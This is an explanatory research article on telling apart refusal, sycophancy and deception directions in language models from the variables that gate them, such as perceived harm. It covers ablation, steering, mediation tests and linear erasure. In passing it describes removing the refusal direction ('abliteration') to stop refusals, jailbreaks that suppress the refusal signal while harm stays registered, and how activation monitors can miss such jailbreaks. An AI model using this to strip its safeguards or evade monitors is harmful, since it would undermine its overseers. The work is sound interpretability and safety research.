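# Does a safety-relevant direction encode the behavior or a cause of it? Separating refusal, sycophancy and deception from the variables that gate them

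## What a direction is, and why removing a behavior does not show what was removed

To study the internal computations of a large language model, interpretability researchers often look for a direction, which is a line through the space of the model's internal numbers along which some property of the text, such as its sentiment or language, appears to vary. They have done this for safety-relevant behaviors, including refusal (declining a harmful request), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. They find a candidate direction, remove it while the model runs, and check whether the behavior stops.

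When removing a direction stops a behavior, the result does not show what the direction represented. Refusal is the best-known case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from each of 13 open chat models, and refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. The direction may have carried the decision to refuse, but a model would also stop refusing if it no longer represented requests as harmful, and might stop if the intervention had damaged it more broadly. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation.

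### The residual stream and two token positions

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for layers to store different information in different parts of the vector space. The values at a given layer and token are the model's activations there.

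A direction is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to stand for one variable. They can't read its meaning from its coordinates because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. A direction's meaning depends on which inputs produce a high value along it and on what later layers do with that value.

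Chat models receive the user's request inside a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The instruction token is the last token of the request, and the decision token is the last template token before the reply. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so what the model computes at the instruction token can affect the decision token, but not the reverse. The instruction token is therefore a natural place to look for causes of a refusal, and the decision token for the refusal itself, although a signal's position alone doesn't prove that it is either one.

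### Finding, adding and removing a direction

Researchers usually estimate a direction from two contrasting sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged the activations over each set, at a fixed layer and token, and subtracted one mean from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the mean activation vector of a set and r is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂.

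Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation x while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength. A positive α moves the activation toward the average for harmful prompts, and a negative one moves it away.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂, and the subtraction sets that amount to zero. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), ablation gives (0, 4), whatever the 3 stood for. Every prompt now has the same value along the direction, so later layers cannot use it to tell prompts apart. Zero is not always a neutral value, because harmless prompts may typically have a nonzero value along r̂, which ablation also erases.

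A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations without changing the model. It is often a weighted sum of activations compared with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses that this information may have no causal connection to the model's output.

### Four causal structures behind one result

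A gating variable is one that the model computes before the behavior and that the behavior depends on. For example, perceived harmfulness gates refusal if the model refuses because it represents the request as harmful. A behavior-specific feature affects the behavior without changing the gating variables. If a refusal-specific feature were removed, the model would still represent a harmful request as harmful but would comply with it.

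At least four causal structures predict that ablating a direction will stop refusals. They differ in whether they predict that the model will still classify the request as harmful under the same ablation.

| What the direction carries | Harm judgment after ablation (harmful request) | Harm judgment after steering (harmless request) |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal variable itself | Still "harmful" | Still "harmless" |
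| An upstream cause, perceived harm | Changes to "harmless" | Changes to "harmful" |
| A mixture of the two | Weakens, or changes for some requests | Shifts toward "harmful" |
| Nothing specific: the edit disturbs the model in general | Erratic, and unrelated abilities suffer | Erratic, and random directions of equal size do much the same |

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took this kind of measurement in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They steered models on harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along their refusal direction generally left the answer at "no", while steering along a separate harmfulness direction changed it to "yes".

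The second measurement has to target the right variable. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open model. The refusal rate fell from 0.25 to 0.00, while scores for moral judgment barely differed (0.73 versus 0.75). This is evidence against general damage or a wholesale loss of moral knowledge. It is weaker evidence about whether the model still registered each request as harmful, a narrower task than telling right from wrong in a story.

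### How a direction comes to mix two variables

Mixtures arise easily, because the subtraction cannot separate variables that changed together in the prompts. Suppose the activation is

x = h·a + f·b + everything else

where h is 1 if the model registers harm and 0 if not, f is 1 if it is about to refuse, and a and b are the directions that carry these two facts. If everything else averages out, the difference in means is

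r = Δh·a + Δf·b

where Δh and Δf are the differences between the two sets in the average of h and of f. A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and accepts nearly all the harmless ones. Both differences are then close to 1, and r is roughly a + b. Collecting more prompts of the same sort does not help. Researchers need prompts in which harm and refusal come apart, such as harmful requests that the model accepts.

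By the same algebra, ablating a mixture of the two directions can eliminate refusal while only weakening the harm judgment. Suppose the harm direction a and the refusal direction b have equal length and lie at right angles. Ablating their sum from an activation that contains only a leaves ½a − ½b, so half the harm signal remains and the refusal signal falls below zero.

Even the literature mixes up the two contrasts. Reblitz-Richardson, following Arditi and colleagues, describes the refusal direction as the difference between refused and accepted requests, but Arditi and colleagues subtracted harmless requests from harmful ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting sets often also differ by accident in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models had to tell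 whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. Their successes on contradiction items almost always coincided with printing the label "contradiction", so a vector meant to capture better reasoning captured a preference for that label.

Reasoning models sometimes write, before answering, that they seem to be in a test. In earlier studies, steering models away from this evaluation awareness reduced refusals, which suggested that models refuse more when they notice a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the steering reduced refusals by reducing awareness or by affecting refusal directly. They located 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when models wrote about being tested, and held each one at its average value from the rest of the reasoning.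 Remarks about testing, which had appeared in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of runs depending on the model and benchmark, fell to at most 1.4 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that had never mentioned a test. The written remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that lay along a refusal direction. About half of the lost refusal came back, while the remarks about testing did not return. So a good part of the apparent effect of awareness on refusal came from overlap between the neurons' output and the refusal direction. This estimate depends on what the refusal direction represents, which is ambiguous. If that direction partly carries perceived harm, the restored half of refusal partly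 reflects perceived harm too.

### General disturbance

The last row of the table has a close parallel in neuroscience. In *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) describe an experiment in which one of them activated a class of cells in the mouse hippocampus and saw aggression decline. Protein markers and a careful review of the videos then revealed mild seizures in some of the mice. The seizures had probably interrupted the fighting, so the decline did not show that these cells inhibit aggression, which had been the obvious conclusion.

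Researchers guard against this with a matched random control, which repeats the intervention with a random direction of equal size. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a fitted direction cut the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies, although it changed the wording of most replies.

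A single random direction is a weak control. A random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) moved the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. On a scale where 1 is the effect of copying in the model's own activations from a correct run at every later layer, their steering vector scored 0.54 and a random direction of the same size scored 0.18. Beating the random direction did not show that the vector's effect was specific, because three other directions of the same size, which they built from real activations and from a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

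*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used stricter controls. It compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal size, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors adjusted to disrupt unrelated prompts to the same degree. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero. The paper cautions that this result does not make the direction a unique representation of the behavior, and that caution applies widely. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) cite the refusal work of Arditi and colleagues as a good precedent because the edited models kept near-normal scores on general benchmarks. Those scores are evidence against broad damage, but they cannot show whether the edit removed refusal or the perception of harm, since a model that had stopped noticing harm would still be able to do school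 mathematics.

Benchmarks can also miss damage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models from two families on decisions that contained nothing to refuse, before and after removing the refusal direction. The original models refused none of 10,800 decisions. After the edit, the models' optimism shifted, they used fewer words expressing uncertainty, and the confidence they expressed rose in one family and fell in the other.

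### What depends on the answer

The most immediate use of a direction is monitoring. A developer can track the value along the direction while a model runs and raise an alarm when it is high. If the direction carries perceived harm, the alarm can still go off when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) has succeeded, but if it carries refusal, the alarm does not go off. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks do lower the refusal signal while the model's internal judgment of harm stays in place.

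Someone who steers a model to stop it refusing innocent requests wants to change only refusal. If steering instead lowers the model's perception of harm, it would also affect whatever else depends on that perception, such as the warnings the model attaches to medical advice. Steering can also have side effects because directions overlap. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a model toward sycophancy made jailbreaks succeed more often, and steering it away made them succeed less often. For vectors that correlated strongly with the refusal direction, removing the shared component reduced these effects and partly restored the model's safety behavior.

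Claims about safety training also depend on whether a direction is labeled correctly. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The model's representation of moral content had a similarity of 0.757 to its earlier form, while the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent before post-training. On that evidence, post-training built a new control on top of existing moral knowledge. This conclusion holds only if the direction represents refusal. If it mostly represented perceived harm, the same results would be evidence that post-training had built a new way of registering harm.

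### Control and meaning

Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", meaning that ablating it stops refusals of harmful requests and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones. Both results would follow if the direction carried refusal, but also if it carried perceived harm, because a model that registers harm in a question about yoga will refuse to answer it. The phrase therefore describes what an experimenter can control by editing the direction, but doesn't settle what the direction represents.

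Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as their running example. Intervening on a direction can support the claim that editing it changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it is the refusal mechanism. This is because a steering vector may entangle several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

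Even as a claim about control, "necessary and sufficient" needs care. *Neurobiological reduction* describes a chain of four units in which activating the first evokes a behavior and blocking it prevents the behavior. The first unit looks necessary and sufficient, but it is not sufficient if the behavior needs the summed input of all four, and it is not necessary if the others can compensate for its loss. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) treats the effects of adding and removing a direction as separate properties, because an added direction can work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. An unusually large steering vector is one warning sign of this. The vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were 77 and 26 times as large as the normal change in the models' own activations, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to that size.

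Shih and colleagues also give an example of better evidence about meaning. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they edited the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases on one version of the task and 91 percent on another, against about 2 percent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. The model therefore used the edited value as a state in a computation that the experimenters had not edited. For a supposed harm direction, the equivalent would be an edit that changes both the model's refusal and its answer to a separate question about whether the request is harmful.

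## Mediation tests for locating a variable upstream of the behavior

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. For refusal, the cause is the harmfulness of a request, the suspected mediator is an internal refusal signal, and the outcome is the model's refusal. Mediation tests show whether the upstream variable remains after an intervention and how much of its effect reaches the outcome without passing through the mediator.

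### Direct and indirect effects

Interpretability researchers have adopted the definitions in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Suppose a cause X changes from a reference value x* to x. Let Z(x) be the value the mediator Z takes when X = x, without intervention on Z, and let Y(x, z) be the outcome when X = x and Z = z.

| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | The cause changes and the mediator follows |
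| Controlled direct | Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z) | The cause changes while the experimenter fixes the mediator at z |
| Natural direct | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | The cause changes but the mediator keeps its old value |
| Natural indirect | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | The cause stays put but the mediator takes the value it would have had after the change |

In Pearl's running example, a drug causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The natural direct effect is the benefit of the drug if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the benefit of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding other variables fixed cannot block the direct path. According to *Causal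 Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992, as the "pure direct effect".

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in other systems. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient. A statement such as "80 percent of the effect passes through the mediator" therefore means little unless the two effects add up to the total.

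Natural effects are hard to measure in human subjects because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But researchers can run a network under both conditions and copy values from one run into the other. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2 models. After the words "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a proportional change of 92.6, which is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had taken for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

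In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total, which Vig and colleagues found surprising for a nonlinear network. Their mediators were components of the model, but an indirect effect through a direction still needs interpreting because the direction may be a mixture of variables.

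### A worked example

Consider a toy model in which h is 1 if the model registers a request as harmful and 0 if it does not. The model computes a refusal signal

r = 1.5h + u

where u stands for everything else that pushes toward or away from refusal, such as the wording of a jailbreak. For ordinary requests, u = 0. The model then computes a refusal score

s = 2r + 0.5h

and refuses if s is above 2. An ordinary harmless request scores 0. An ordinary harmful request has r = 1.5 and scores 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5.

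The total effect of harm on the score is thus 3.5. Keeping h at 0 and setting r to 1.5 gives the natural indirect effect, 3.0, which is 86 percent of the total. Setting h to 1 and keeping r at 0 gives the natural direct effect, 0.5. The controlled direct effect is also 0.5, whatever value r is fixed at, because the score is linear.

The reply is not linear, because the model either refuses or complies. With r fixed at 0.9, harm raises the score from 1.8 to 2.3 and changes the reply. With r fixed at 0 or 1.5, harm has no direct effect on the reply. If the threshold were 3.2 instead of 2, neither path alone would cause a refusal, and both natural effects on the reply would be zero even though harm causes every refusal. Counting refusals can therefore hide effects that show up in a continuous score, such as the log-odds that the reply begins with a refusal.

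If h and r lie along perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference-in-means direction for ordinary requests points 1 unit along the harm direction and 1.5 units along the refusal direction. An ordinary harmful request lies on this line, so ablating the difference-in-means direction sets both variables to zero.

| Intervention on a harmful request | h afterwards | r afterwards | Score | Reply |
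|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Refuses |
| Ablate the mixed direction, after the model has computed r | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Remove only r | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Complies |
| Remove h before the model computes r | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Remove h after the model has computed r | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Refuses |

Three of the four interventions stop the refusal, and only removing r leaves the harm judgment intact. Ablating the mixed direction gives the same results as removing h early, so asking the model about harm cannot distinguish them. Intervening in a late layer can, because once the model has computed r, removing pure h no longer stops the refusal but ablating the mixed direction does. As the last row shows, a researcher who tested only late layers would see refusals continue after removing h and could wrongly conclude that harm is not a cause.

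### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes prompts for every combination of the suspected cause and the behavior. For refusal, it needs harmful requests that the model complies with, such as successful jailbreaks, and harmless requests that the model refuses, such as a question about killing a computer process.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | u = 0, r = 1.5, s = 3.5 | u = −1.5, r = 0, s = 0.5 |
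| Harmless request | u = 1.5, r = 1.5, s = 3.0 | u = 0, r = 0, s = 0 |

Within the top row, h is always 1, so subtracting accepted requests from refused ones gives a pure refusal direction. Within the left column, r is always 1.5, so subtracting harmless requests from harmful ones gives a pure harm direction. A crossed design also gives researchers real examples where the model represents harm without refusing, which they can compare with the activations their interventions produce.

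The separation depends on how closely the prompts within each row and column match. Some jailbreaks work by disguising the request, so the model may represent little harm in a request that a human labels harmful. If h were only 0.2 in the accepted harmful requests, the supposed refusal direction would contain 0.8 units of harm. The model can also refuse some requests more strongly than others. A harmless request with u = 1.1 scores 2.2, just above the threshold. Subtracting it from an ordinary harmful request gives 1 unit of harm and 0.4 units of refusal signal, although the model refused both. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching prompts on the refusal score instead of on whether the model refused.

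Jailbreaks also have a distinctive style, with long preambles and role-play, so the contrast will capture that style unless the refused requests have similar wrappers.

### Asking for the upstream judgment after the intervention

The most direct check on an ablation is to ask the ablated model whether the request was harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did in their steering experiments. But the answer is also a behavior, so the intervention can affect it directly. A direction that makes the model say "no" to everything would produce both refusals and denials of harm. Reply inversion requires the model to reply affirmatively if the request is harmful, so a tendency to say "no" and a judgment that the request is harmful lead to opposite answers.

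When asked whether a request is harmful, the model can attend back to the request and classify it afresh. If the ablation affected only a few tokens, the model may answer "harmful" even though the harm signal was missing when it chose how to reply. That answer would show that the model can recognize harm, but not that it had done so at the decision token. Researchers can apply the intervention to every token, including those of the question. They can also train a probe for harm on ordinary runs and read it at the decision token of the edited run. If the probe relied partly on the refusal signal, however, its reading will fall when that signal is removed, even if the harm signal is unchanged.

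### Clamping one variable while moving another

Researchers measure direct effects by clamping a variable, which means recording its value in one run and writing that value into the activations in another. In the toy model, changing h from 0 to 1 while clamping r at 0 gives a score of 0.5, the direct effect of harm. Clamping h and changing r shows whether the refusal signal can affect the reply while perceived harm stays fixed. Feng and colleagues used a form of clamping when they preserved their neurons' output along a refusal direction. The same design can test whether a model's confidence mediates its decision to decline a question.

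The test overstates mediation if the clamped direction is a mixture. Suppose a researcher clamps the mixed direction from the toy model at its harmless value, after the model has computed both variables. The entire difference between harmful and harmless requests lies along that direction, so the score stays at 0. The researcher would conclude that the refusal signal carries 100 percent of the effect of harm, when the true figure is 86 percent.

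If the model stores copies of the refusal signal at several tokens or in several directions, and the researcher clamps only one copy, the effect that passes through the others will look direct. Researchers can check for this error by clamping more tokens and layers, which should shrink the apparent direct effect.

### Interchange interventions and learned subspaces

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run a model on a base prompt but replace some of its activations with those from a source prompt. If the base is harmless and the source is harmful, swapping r alone raises the toy model's score from 0 to 3.0, and this increase is the natural indirect effect. Swapping h before the model computes r gives 3.5, and swapping h afterwards gives 0.5. Unlike ablation, a swap inserts a value that the model has produced.

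Researchers must choose where in the network to make the swap, and variables rarely coincide with single neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-neuron network that computes "p and q". The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes p and q, and swapping one neuron can give the wrong answer. If researchers first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap one coordinate, and then undo the rotation, the network behaves exactly as if p or q had changed.

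Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model computes whether a request is harmful and uses the result to decide whether to refuse. The hypothesis predicts the reply for every pair of base and source prompts, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swapping the chosen coordinates produces those replies as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable in the hypothesis, plus a leftover subspace for activity that has no role in the behavior. The researcher must choose the size of each subspace in advance, except in the version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learns it. Testing swaps of increasing size can also show how many dimensions the behavior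 depends on.

Success is measured by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the reply that the hypothesis predicts. This tests a much more detailed claim than ablation does, because the right value has to produce the right reply on each pair of prompts. But even a perfect score doesn't fully establish what the subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Using DAS, they found a subspace that behaved with 100 percent accuracy like a record of whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not their relation. A subspace that appears to hold perceived harm could similarly hold the topic of the request, from which later layers compute the harm.

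### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping a subspace can change a model's behavior even if the model does not normally use that subspace. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and they call such a direction disconnected. The second unit can affect the output but is always 0, and they call it dormant.

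Now suppose we swap the value along the direction halfway between the first and second units from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run, although neither unit normally contributes to the output. The disconnected unit differs between the two runs, and the swap uses that difference to activate the dormant unit.

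Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". To do this, it has to keep track of which name came first. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this variable in both the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden part of that layer's MLP, the component that processes each token separately. The MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden part have no effect on the output.

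| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Reduction after removing the disconnected part | Answers flipped by the full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |
| The whole hidden MLP activation | −8% | – | 0% |

A reduction above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect after removal of the part that has no downstream effect, as the toy example predicts. Swapping the whole MLP activation also had no useful effect, so swapping a single direction within it appeared to do more than swapping all of it.

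Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to both the test and the evidence. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores leaves only 20 percent of its effect, so the swap from x = 5 into x = 1 yields 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore also rejects a correct answer, because the activations a network produces lie in a restricted region, and nothing prevents this region from extending along dimensions that the next layer ignores.

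Wu and colleagues read the success rate of about 4 percent in GPT-2 as a failure to find anything. They criticized the percentage reduction because it can be large without changing any answers. For example, a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently moves the odds halfway is important even if it never flips an answer alone. In another experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that this may produce a direction that only returns one particular answer, and that researchers should train on many pairs and test on others.

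Both groups found the name-order variable in the residual stream at layer 8 and concluded that the MLP carries little of it. Wu and colleagues have the better argument about the test, because the test fails on a known case. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units in the toy network swaps the "illusory" and genuine directions. Their warning about learned directions still stands, because a search that rewards any change in behavior will select a dormant pathway if it finds one. Difference-in-means directions are less vulnerable to this problem, since a dormant direction has the same value in both sets of prompts and the subtraction cancels it.

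### Linear erasure

Ablating one direction may leave traces of the variable in other directions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The method relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, finds the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it. The paper's concept scrubbing procedure repeats this at every layer, which prevents later layers from restoring the concept in linear form.

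Unlike ablation, erasure tests whether the behavior still depends on the concept after linear access to it is gone. In the toy model, LEACE gives every prompt the average value of h. If half the prompts are harmful, every h becomes 0.5 before the model computes r, every score becomes 1.75, and the model accepts everything. If 60 percent are harmful, every score becomes 2.1 and the model refuses everything. The result to report is the difference in refusal rate between harmful and harmless prompts, which is zero in both cases, because the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts.

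LEACE also removes anything that predicts the concept being erased. With ordinary prompts, r predicts h perfectly, so erasing h after the model has computed r also erases the refusal signal. If the four cells of the crossed design contain equal numbers of prompts, r and h are uncorrelated and LEACE removes only h. When the cells can't be balanced, researchers can use SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes as preserving the relation between the activations and a chosen label, here refusal.

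The guarantee has two further limits. It covers only linear classifiers, whereas the later layers of a transformer are not linear. It also applies only to the dataset as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and that equal averages overall do not ensure equal averages within each subgroup. After erasure, harm could therefore still be readable among refused requests alone.

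### Measuring every behavior under every intervention

A matrix of interventions and outcomes shows what else each intervention changed. In the toy model, steering h by 1 unit in an early layer on a harmless request changes the harm judgment and raises the refusal score by 3.5. Steering r by 1.5 units raises the score by 3.0 but does not change the judgment. This asymmetry is evidence that h is upstream of r, since steering an upstream variable affects both measurements while steering a downstream one affects only the refusal score. But a direction that mixes h and r also affects both, so researchers still have to repeat the measurements in a late layer, where pure h has lost most of its influence.

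*How Far Can You Steer?* filled in such a matrix for seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. It steered each behavior and measured the other six at seven depths in four models, for 1,176 measurements in total. Every steering vector was one fifth the typical size of the residual stream at its layer. The cosine similarity between two directions had a correlation of only 0.290 with the effect of steering one behavior on the other, and 0.042 when signs were ignored. Overlap between directions therefore weakly predicted the sign of a side effect and barely predicted its size, so researchers have to run the interventions to fill in the matrix.

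All seven outcomes in that matrix were behaviors, so it cannot separate a behavior from its causes. Doing that requires columns for the suspected upstream variables, such as perceived harm or the user's apparent intent. The response format also matters. The main experiments scored choices between two answers, but a judge model also rated free-form replies from 0 to 4. In those replies, sycophancy changed as expected, from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 without steering to 2.25 under negative steering, but did not rise under positive steering, where it was 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 under steering in either direction.

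The table should also include columns for unrelated abilities. When *How Far Can You Steer?* chose steering strengths that kept losses on three protected benchmarks within 3 percentage points, scores on a separate set of school mathematics problems still fell by an average of 10.24 points.

### The token a direction comes from

The token at which researchers read activations affects which variable they find. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and tokens used to build the direction. It tested three models on 20 targets, such as mentioning a cat, writing with many emoji, or refusing. Directions from the last token of a prompt that requested the behavior succeeded in 47.6 percent of cases on average, compared with 19.8 percent for directions averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed the behavior.

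Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the best directions come from states in which the model is about to produce the behavior, and that a record of what it has already written is much less useful. They could make a cleaner comparison on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the computation is largely over once the answer appears. Directions from states just before the answer again steered much better than directions from states that included it. Some directions built from a prompt together with its answer did work well, with an average success rate of 42.6 percent. When the researchers removed the part of these directions that lay along a direction from just before the behavior, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

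Researchers often choose the layer and token at which a direction steers best. Given these results, that choice probably favors signals about the coming reply over signals about the reasons for it. A harm direction from the instruction token might steer refusal less well than a direction from the decision token but still represent harm better. The evidence is indirect, since refusal was only one of the 20 targets and Ye and colleagues did not measure any upstream judgment.

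A direction taken from the decision token also picks up the chat template and the last words of the prompt. To remove these, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activations of a shortened prompt, containing only the final question and the start of the answer, from those of the full prompt. In one model, this raised the success rate of simple averaged directions from 28.8 to 86.3 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for ordinary subtraction of contrasting prompts. For a harm direction, the harmful and harmless prompts should likewise share their template and final words and differ only in what makes the request harmful.

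### Unnatural activations and compensation

Every intervention risks putting the model into a state that it never reaches on its own. Swaps reduce this risk but do not remove it, because two values that are each normal can form an abnormal combination. For example, a strong refusal signal on a harmless request is abnormal if the model never refuses harmless requests, and the reply after such a swap may then reveal little about ordinary refusals. In GPT-2, the MLP swap by Makelov and colleagues pushed the layer's output outside its normal range, along a direction that the layer usually affects only slightly. Researchers can detect such states by comparing the edited activations with those from real prompts in the matching cell of a crossed design.

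Later layers can also compensate for an intervention. Suppose a later layer of the toy model adds 2 to the score whenever it detects harm without a refusal signal. Removing r would then leave a score of 2.5, and the model would still refuse. The refusal signal would appear to have no effect, although it contributes 3.0 to the score in every ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that normally inactive components in language models can take over in this way after an ablation. Holding the later components at their ordinary values during the ablation prevents the compensation, and the toy model's score falls to 0.5. An ablation that leaves the behavior unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the variable plays no part.

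### An order for the tests

Some of these tests depend on the results of others, which suggests the following order.

1. Choose a continuous score for the behavior and a separate measure of the suspected cause. Confirm on unedited runs that changing the cause changes the score.
2. Build the crossed design, match its cells on the strength of the behavior and on wording, and check that the model registers the cause where the labels say it should. If the model almost never separates the cause from the behavior, no contrast of prompts will separate them either.
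3. Estimate one direction for the cause and one for the behavior, at both the instruction token and the decision token. Set aside some prompts for testing.
4. Ablate and steer along each direction, with several matched random controls, and record the upstream judgment, the behavior and some unrelated abilities each time. If the judgment changes along with the behavior, the direction carries the cause or a mixture.
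5. Repeat the ablation layer by layer. If the behavior stops depending on the direction in late layers while the judgment still changes, the direction carries an upstream cause. If late ablation changes both, it is probably a mixture.
6. Swap the mediator between prompts to measure the indirect effect, and clamp it to measure the direct effect. Give a percentage only if the two add up to roughly the total effect.
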